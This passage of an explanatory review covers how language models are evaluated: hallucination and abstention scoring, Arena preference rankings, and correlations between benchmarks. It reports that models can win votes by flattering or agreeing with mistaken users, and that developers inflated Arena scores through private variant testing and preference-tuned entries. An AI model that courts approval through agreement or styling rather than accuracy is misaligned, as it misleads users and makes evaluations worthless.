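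The highest-scoring model also varies by subject. In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering and the humanities, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Is declining an ability or a setting?

Admitting ignorance depends partly on ability, because a model has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. It also depends on how likely an answer must be before the model gives it, a threshold that a developer can adjust.

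Suppose Model A declined 29 more questions, so that it answered 55, as B did. If it chose them at random, it would lose about 21 right answers and avoid only 8 wrong ones, and its index would fall from 36 to about 24. To match B, it would have to lose only 10 right answers and avoid 19 wrong ones, which it could do only if it had some way of identifying its weaker answers.

Language models have some of this ability. Wei and colleagues asked models for their best guess and how confident they were in it, as a percentage. The models consistently overstated their confidence, but their more confident answers were right more often. The team also asked a model the same question 100 times. Answers that came up more often were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview, how often an answer came up roughly matched how often such answers were right. On both checks, o1-preview and GPT-4o did better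 than their smaller versions.

Training can affect how confident a model must be before it answers. Most benchmarks give no credit for declining, and Jackson and colleagues cite Adam Kalai and others, who argue that this teaches models to guess. Developers can counter this by rewarding caution during training. The AA-Omniscience prompt tells models that declining is better than being wrong but doesn't give the size of the penalty, so it leaves unclear how confident they should be before answering. To get the best index, even a model with perfect judgement would need to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure. Some of those answers would be wrong, so its hallucination rate would be above zero.

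Users can also change the rate by adjusting the model's effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, possibly because longer reasoning produced a larger number of plausible answers, some of them false.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. It can't have stored many of these facts, and the rate doesn't reflect any right answers it withheld. Researchers could separate knowledge from caution better by requiring a best guess and a confidence level for every question. They could then count the right guesses and use the same data to calculate how the model would score at any confidence threshold.

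### What the questions leave out

Jackson and colleagues chose the six domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages. That supports the relevance of the subjects, but the paper doesn't test whether a higher index means fewer factual mistakes in actual legal or medical work. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources are American or British. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which may also favour OpenAI's models, as the paper acknowledges.

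Professional work also usually calls for longer answers. Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long responses containing many facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) proposes testing this by asking a model five questions separately, then all together in one request, and comparing the answers.

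The ban on tools is the largest difference from ordinary use. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so a model with web search could look most of them up. Search makes stored facts less valuable and makes it more useful for a model to detect when it lacks an answer, since it can then look one up instead of guessing. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which recalls fairly few facts but has a hallucination rate of only 26%, may suit systems with search tools.

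They also argue that stored knowledge is useful even when a model can search. Searching takes time and money, and a model that doesn't recognise an abbreviation may search for the wrong thing. This is plausible, but their evidence is a single example from a chat application. To measure how much stored knowledge helps, researchers would have to give the same search tool to models with different amounts of knowledge and compare their answers.

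## Arena: ranking models by which answer people prefer

Many requests to chatbots, such as for a cover letter or advice about a quarrel with a neighbour, have no single right answer, unlike the questions in AA-Omniscience. Arena, a public website, instead ranks models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. When it took its present name in January 2026, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

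### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, without the models' names. They can choose either answer, declare a tie or reject both, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings.

A plain win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a rating and looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes. On Arena's scale, the chance that a voter prefers A's answer to B's is

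P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

This is the same kind of formula as an item response model, with a rival model in place of a question. If A has a rating of 1,500 and B has 1,400, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so A should win 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%, of the votes. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

| Lead in points | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
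|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of votes | 51% | 57% | 64% | 76% | 91% |

As with item response models, the zero point is arbitrary, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself. A rating reflects how a model's answers fare against those of the other models, and it depends on who votes and which prompts they write. Ratings are calculated without reference to correct answers, so if voters regularly prefer well-written false answers to clumsy true ones, the model that produces the false answers will get the higher rating.

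### What moves a vote

Accuracy matters to Arena voters. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 English-language Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. They had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how much this score and various features of style affected the votes. Accuracy was the most valued attribute, although its weight varied widely between users and prompts. The accuracy scores are estimates, and when a second language model scored a sample, the two models agreed on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high about 81% of the time.

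Voters can only reward accuracy that they recognise. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes, and another user, who asked about COVID vaccine safety, dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. The sample is too small to show how often this happens. But *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites earlier research in which people were less sensitive to errors than advanced language models were, and favoured answers that shared their stance. A model can therefore gain votes by agreeing with people who are wrong.

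Outside judges often disagree with the voters. For *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, three experts reviewed 100 samples and agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties; chance would have produced 50% agreement. Surge AI, a data company with a commercial interest in the matter, disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it examined. Some of these disagreements are surely voters' mistakes, but in others the voter may have been the better judge, because only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted.

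Longer answers tend to win. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots' answers in a blind contest modelled on Arena. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Formatting and wording can matter as much as length, or more. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. After adjusting for which model wrote each answer and for the answer's other measured features, it found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in length was associated with 8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11% for bold text and 17% for a more varied vocabulary. In an otherwise even contest,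 these would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52%, 53% and 54% respectively.

Tone also affects which answers people prefer. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that very positive answers on Arena beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Emoji made almost no difference after the team controlled for length, formatting and sentiment. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that the preferred answers in several sets of preference data were slightly less human-like.

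Different groups of voters also prefer different models. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 within political groups and 1.3 within ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Arena's voters are self-selected, so its ranking depends partly on who visits the site.

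### Adjusting for style

In August 2024 the team behind Arena introduced style control, which tries to separate how an answer looks from what it contains. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. For each battle, the team measured the two answers' length and counted their headings, bold passages and lists. It turned each feature into a relative difference:

(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

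A 20-token gap gives 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. The team rescaled these differences and added them to the Bradley-Terry calculation, which then estimated each feature's effect together with the models' ratings. The adjusted rating predicts how a model would do against rivals whose answers match its own in length and formatting.

Length mattered far more than formatting in these Arena votes. Its coefficient was 0.249, while no formatting feature had one above 0.031. This means that, between two equally rated models, an answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in relative length would win about 56% of the votes, the same effect as a lead of about 43 rating points. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjusted ranking has been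 Arena's default since May 2025.

This adjustment can remove real quality along with padding. A worked explanation makes a mathematics answer longer and may also make it more useful, and it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether people preferred the length or the usefulness. LMSYS acknowledged this problem. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language together, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

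In the experiment by Huang, Wang and colleagues, one chatbot's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 after its agent trained it further using people's votes. Even with style control, its deficit against a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35. Either the longer answers were also better, or the adjustment didn't remove the full effect of length.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena that differed from the one people could download, and it reached second place. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

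In Surge AI's example of Maverick's style, the model was asked what time it was and replied with bold text, bulleted options and emoji, but didn't answer the question. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the ranking for style and sentiment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) also discuss Llama 4 in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed criticism of Arena. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as the paper discloses. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

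The researchers' main complaint concerns private testing. A developer could enter several unreleased models under codenames, see how each one did, and make only the best public. To find out how common this was, they collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the months before Llama 4's release and 10 to Google, but none to academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker.

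Publishing only the best result from several variants inflates a rating even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten variants that all have a true rating of 1,400, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. Some will score above 1,400 by luck, and the highest will be about 1.5 standard errors above it on average, so the published rating will be around 1,415. With 27 variants, it will be around 1,420. A competitor that enters a single, equally good model will average 1,400.

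Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. That 17-point gap is well within the margin of error, which is around 20 points either way for each rating. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Chance is a less likely explanation for this 38-point gap, so private testing probably helped to identify a version that people actually preferred.

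The researchers also simulated a family of variants of differing quality. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from testing 10 variants in its summary but about 50 points from testing 20 in its main text.

The second complaint is about access to data. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. These prompts are useful partly because they recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

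To estimate the value of such data, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged the answers to 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, which draws its prompts from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

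Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate and slightly lowered its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The training improved the model's answers to the kind of request Arena's users send without adding to its knowledge.

The paper also criticises how Arena retired models. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles. This can distort the ratings of the remaining models, because Bradley-Terry relies on chains of comparisons. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A is expected to beat C even if the two have never been compared. That expectation can be wrong if A was compared with B when most prompts were in English, and B with C when many were in Russian. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

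### Arena's reply and what changed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects most of these claims. It objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible if the variants are equally good, since the standard error with 3,000 votes is roughly six points and the best of 50 would look about 14 points too high. An overestimate of this size would change the expected share of votes by only two percentage points, but it can still move a model several places when ratings are close together, as they were around the two Aya copies.

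LMArena adds that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if "better" means that voters like the model more, and the customised Maverick was better in that sense.

LMArena points out that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer exploits this kind of random variation by publishing only the highest score.

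LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state in a future policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

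The two sides' figures on open models are easier to reconcile. LMArena says open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and criticises the paper for putting the figure at 8.8%. The paper's figure, 8.9% in the published text, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena says its sampling is uneven because it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

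LMArena also objects that the training experiment used ArenaHard, with a language model as judge, so it doesn't show a gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. That makes a gain on Arena likely, but its size could be quite different with human voters.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In 2025 it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), treats any score from votes collected before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena now also publishes a list of retired models.

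If the old votes still count, new votes reduce the bias but don't remove it. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce a 15-point bonus to about 9 points. Arena has not adopted the two main recommendations, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants. Developers may still test several models privately, and the results of unreleased ones stay private. LMArena has defended withholding these results by arguing that people can't check the score of a model they can't use. It also has a financial interest in good relations with developers because it sells them evaluations.

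### Two votes out of 57,477

First place can depend on very few votes, even when nobody is trying to influence the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the ratings exactly. In one Arena dataset, removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

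In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets affect Bradley-Terry ratings more than expected results do. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss lowers its rating nearly twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model would. The voters may have had good reasons for their choices, or they may have clicked the wrong button.

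Removing two random votes would hardly ever have this effect. The result means that the two GPT-4 models were practically tied, so it doesn't cast doubt on a lead of 100 points. Sports rankings can be fragile in the same way. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in the NBA data. MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model rankings, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.7%). The researchers suggest that its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions may explain this. MT-bench also includes only six models, so its leader may simply have had a larger lead.

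Deliberate manipulation takes more votes, but Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred fake votes, among 1.7 million real ones, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

### How closely ratings follow exam scores

Models that do well in exams tend to please voters too, but the match is far from perfect. The chatbots trained for *RSI Arena* in October 2026 provide a useful comparison because they all came from the same base model. Differences in size, which make many benchmarks rank models alike, can't explain the correlations. These are the rank correlations between the ten chatbots' benchmark results and their human ratings, without style control:

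| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | replies to users' requests, scored by a language model | 0.95 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| Typical result on 12 benchmarks | mixed | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 | competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With only ten chatbots, any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so the two mathematics results don't prove that skill in mathematics is irrelevant to voters. But the chatbot that did best on AIME ranked only eighth of the ten with voters. Its agent had trained it on long chains of reasoning, and it scored 66.7%, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's own chatbot, which was built from the same base model and had reasoning switched off. In 8.6% of the top AIME scorer's answers, the hidden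 reasoning used up the whole length limit, and the system had to make the chatbot give a final answer.

Exam scores also have flaws. Two of the chatbots scored 2.3% and 10.3% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing, mainly because they left out the final line that the scoring program required. Human readers would hardly have noticed the omission. After each agent retrained its chatbot using people's votes, the changes in benchmark results were not clearly related to the changes in human ratings (correlation −0.19).

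Two studies report closer agreement, but on weaker evidence. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.97 across 13 models between Arena ratings and scores on a benchmark whose questions require combining several documents. That benchmark was the best match among many tasks, so the high correlation is probably partly luck. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (2025) found high correlations between human ratings and most of 160 benchmarks, but it tested only four models. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so about one in 24 unrelated benchmarks would match the human ranking perfectly by chance.

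Ratings can't match exam scores exactly, because people ask for many things that exams leave out. Visitors to RSI Arena asked most often for analysis (18%) and explanations (15%), and 12% wanted advice. Someone who asks for an explanation can judge whether they now understand the subject, which can't be checked against an answer key. They can also judge whether the answer addressed what they meant and whether its tone suited the occasion. Trust, ethics and safety are harder to judge in a short conversation. When Petrova and colleagues asked people to compare two models on these qualities, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with only 10% when they asked which model was better overall.

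Even a perfect average of everyone's preferences would hide differences in taste. Fradkin and colleagues used their analysis of Arena votes to simulate a service that generates answers from ten models and gives each user the one they would like best. The answers it selected beat those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user, in 65% of comparisons. Yet the models it chose averaged 63 points on an index of exam-style benchmarks, while Gemini scored 70.

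## Fifty-six benchmarks compared: do "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measure different things?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and found that scores on a reasoning test agree with scores on a knowledge test about as closely as they agree with scores on another reasoning test. Developers often report results under headings such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", which suggests that each heading covers a separate ability. If that were so, a model's score on one reasoning test should predict its scores on other reasoning tests better than its scores on knowledge tests.

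### Grouping the tests

The researchers noted what each benchmark's makers said it measured, then grouped benchmarks with similar aims. Where they could, they used categories from HELM, an earlier large comparison of language models. Some groups cover capabilities, and others cover safety topics such as social bias and refusing harmful requests.

The main analysis excludes eight of the 56 benchmarks. Four had saturated, and on the other four, models often lost points for the form of their answers. The prompt for one of these, bAbI, told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a route such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction was bound to get these questions wrong, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

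Of the 48 benchmarks that remained, 17 test capabilities:

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reasoning (8) | GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), LSAT (law-school admission puzzles), LegalSupport, HellaSwag (everyday situations), EntityMatching and DataImputation (database records), Synthetic Reasoning in ordinary language |
| Knowledge (5) | MMLU, MedQA (medical exams), OpenbookQA (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), NaturalQuestions (Google searches) |
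| Comprehension (2) | NarrativeQA (stories), RAFT (sorting texts into categories) |
| Summarisation (2) | XSum, CNN/DailyMail |

Desai and colleagues compared the groups by adapting Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure every trait by every method. For example, a researcher might test algebra and vocabulary, each with a multiple-choice paper and a written one. If the two multiple-choice scores correlate more strongly than the two algebra scores, the method matters more than the subject.

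AI benchmarks don't form such a neat grid, because separate teams built them and few abilities have a test in every format. Desai and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of tests, asking whether results agree within each group and whether they agree more within groups than between them.

### Do the tests rank models alike?

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores. They then compared the average correlation for pairs within a capability group with the average for pairs from different groups. Excluding summarisation, the two averages differed by less than 0.01. The result hardly changed when they separately analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later.

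Summarisation was the only capability group that was distinct from the others. This may have little to do with summarising, because its two tests are the only capability tests scored by counting how many pairs of consecutive words a model's summary shares with a reference summary.

### One ability or two?

A rank correlation uses only each model's total score, so the researchers also examined answers to individual questions. They pooled the questions from two benchmarks, hid 20% of the results and fitted two versions of the simplest item response model to the rest. The versions differed in whether each language model had a single ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each.

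The version with two abilities can represent a model that does well on MMLU and badly on GSM8K, so it should predict the hidden results better. The researchers measured prediction quality by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering.

The table shows how much the second ability raised AUC, expressed as extra correct orderings in 1,000 such comparisons:

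| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from a second ability |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 2 |
| Two reasoning tests | 16 |
| A reasoning test and a knowledge test | 11 |
| Two refusal tests | 21 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 10 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 62 |

A second ability helped slightly less for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. Much of the variety therefore seems to lie within the reasoning group. This is plausible, since the group includes both competition mathematics and matching database records.

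The gains are small partly because both versions also estimate each question's difficulty. That estimate already helps predict who will get the question wrong, which leaves less for a second ability to add. A gain of 11 is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and the safety tests in the last rows provide a comparison.

Refusal tests check whether a model declines harmful requests. Over-refusal tests check whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Models that did better on one kind of test tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Assuming a second ability helped explain these scores far more than it helped explain the reasoning and knowledge scores, so the method can detect when two kinds of test measure different things.

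But these two kinds of test are easy to separate, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first kind and fails the second, and a single ability can't account for both results. For the same reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some other safety tests before fitting the formula, but they don't mention doing so for these. The refusal result shows that the method can separate tests whose scores move in opposite directions. Reasoning and knowledge would be harder to separate, because both tend to improve as models do.

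The rankings also show that BBQ, a test designed to measure social bias, may be mislabelled. Its accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly.

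Equally strong models can give different answers even if their scores reflect a single shared ability. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of models scoring above 60% on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions. The paper attributes this to systematic differences in how models reason, but chance could produce much of the disagreement. If two models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, one will be right and the other wrong on 32% of questions on average.

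### Does the answer format matter more than the subject?

Desai and colleagues next tested whether a benchmark's format explains its results better than its subject does. They used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal groups because each includes more than one format. The three formats were multiple choice, written answers compared with a key, and written answers judged by another language model. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format.

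Format and concept both made a difference, but the coefficient for format was larger (0.275, against 0.138 for concept). When the researchers distinguished only between judged answers and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of format. All but one of the refusal tests used a language model as judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests did, so a regression can't easily separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. That points to an effect of format, but it is only one test.

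*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, comparing 89 benchmarks using 32 models. The ranking of models on MMLU's history questions was closer to their ranking on MMLU's chemistry questions than to their ranking on a history test from another source. The MMLU tests' shared format could explain this, but so could their shared source, since a model that had trained on one had probably trained on the other. An experiment can rule out the second explanation by changing only the format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this and found that the order of the models often reversed, but it tested only three small models on two sets of questions about gender bias.

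Format doesn't seem to explain why reasoning and knowledge tests agree so well. When each test in Desai and colleagues' study is classed as either multiple-choice or written, pairs that combine a reasoning test with a knowledge test share a format only slightly more often (20 of 40, or 50%) than pairs of reasoning tests do (12 of 28, or 43%).

### Epoch AI's correlations

The research group Epoch AI published a similar comparison using benchmark results it had already collected. It sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Across 17 benchmarks (15, according to its description of the method), the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

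So Epoch AI did find a small difference between categories. Its categories may work better because two coding tests have more in common than the eight tests that Desai and colleagues call reasoning. But Epoch AI has no knowledge category, so its figures can't show whether knowledge is separate from reasoning.

The figures are also less certain than they look, because some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, an analysis of over 40 benchmarks, found that the choice of method can significantly change how well benchmarks appear to agree. It advises using at least ten models, according to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026). Desai and colleagues used 53, which is a clear improvement.

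Even with a median correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks can also rank models differently in practice. Zhang (2026) analysed 61 models and 24 benchmarks and reports an average agreement of 0.52 on Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. At 0.52, two benchmarks disagree about which of two models is better 24% of the time.

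Some of that disagreement comes from how developers trained their models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it, and rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. This suggests that a model can do unusually well on one test because it was trained on that kind of task, even if it has no greater underlying ability. However, the extra training changes what the test measures, from what a model can already do to how well it does after training.

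### Height and vocabulary

Among children aged four to twelve, taller children know more words. Height and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age, but measuring a child's height doesn't test their vocabulary. Among children exactly ten years old, the correlation would be much weaker. A year of extra reading might teach a child many words without making them taller.

Language models also differ in something like age, since larger and newer ones tend to do better at almost everything. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL.

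A simple calculation shows how a wide range of models can hide a real difference. Suppose each score is the sum of three independent parts: the model's overall strength, its talent for either reasoning or knowledge, and a quirk of the particular test. The talents and quirks each have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely values are spread). Only the variance of overall strength changes between the two rows:

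| Variance of overall strength | Two reasoning tests | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (very different models) | 10/11 = 0.91 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| 1 (similar models) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The two talents are equally separate in both rows, but the gap between the correlations is 0.33 among similar models and 0.09 among very different ones. Epoch AI's gap of 0.11 would fit the first row.

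Desai and colleagues' models varied a great deal, from a version of Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to DeepSeek V3 with 685 billion, and included OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Splitting the models by release date didn't solve this problem, because the newer half still included both very small and very large models. The researchers acknowledge that they did not adjust for overall ability, and suggest removing its effect statistically in future work.

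In the calculation, though, a wide range of models only narrows the gap, while Desai and colleagues found none. A likely reason is that their groups don't separate the tests by the abilities they require. MedQA, which they count as a knowledge test, also requires reasoning from symptoms to a diagnosis. HellaSwag is grouped with the reasoning tests but relies on knowing how everyday events usually unfold.

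Wu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing benchmarks without correlating their scores. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each benchmark, they searched a large collection of ordinary text for words whose perplexity best predicted the models' scores. They then checked whether models that had high perplexity on one benchmark's words also had high perplexity on another's.

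On this measure, tests of the same function had an average correlation of 0.285, and tests of different functions 0.105. Mathematics and logic were fairly close, at 0.21, while coding was the most separate. The correlations between benchmark scores were around 0.8 whether or not the tests had the same function. The perplexity results may be less reliable because the team searched about 17 million candidate words using only 32 models, so some words will have matched a benchmark by luck. The team reports that the method also worked for models it had not used in the search.

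### Missing tests

The tests that might best separate reasoning from knowledge are absent from Desai and colleagues' results. The researchers dropped some benchmarks because of their answer format, including WikiFact, which asks for isolated facts, and the abstract version of Synthetic Reasoning, which includes working out a rule from examples. These two were the closest equivalents to AA-Omniscience and ARC, respectively. None of the 56 benchmarks uses ARC's grids. The researchers also excluded tests that need human raters or involve more than one exchange, so the results include nothing like Arena or the games in ARC-AGI-3.

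The reasoning tests also gave models little room to work through a problem. On multiple-choice questions, the prompt usually told models to reply with only a letter or a word, and the researchers limited the answer to five tokens. A model without hidden reasoning therefore had to answer almost immediately, whereas a person taking the LSAT can make notes or draw a diagram. Under those conditions, a reasoning test may depend more on what a model has already learned, which would make it more like a knowledge test.

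Adding some of the missing tests may not be enough to separate reasoning from knowledge. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered scores on 133 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1, Humanity's Last Exam and Arena. Apart from overall strength, the main difference it found was between coding and long documents on one side and web research and competition mathematics on the other.

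Tests of pure recall have separated knowledge from reasoning more clearly, since some models' AA-Omniscience scores did not match their general ability. A stricter test would compare how well many models of similar overall strength recall isolated facts and apply unfamiliar rules when given enough tokens to reason.

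## Does one general factor lie behind the scores?

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, whatever the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. He proposed that a single general intelligence, g, lay behind it.

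*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on different tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that one general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. This pattern is well established, and researchers have found similar factors in dogs, orangutans and deer, but they still disagree about its cause.

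### Three explanations of the pattern in people

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) outlines the main positions on the general factor, g. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and later writers suggested processing speed or brain efficiency. If people differ in such a resource and every test draws on it, their scores on different tests will be correlated.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a common resource behind them. He proposed that the mind has many small abilities and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities of equal importance, and each test score is the sum of 50 chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. That is close to the average correlation between human test scores, although the example includes no general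 ability.

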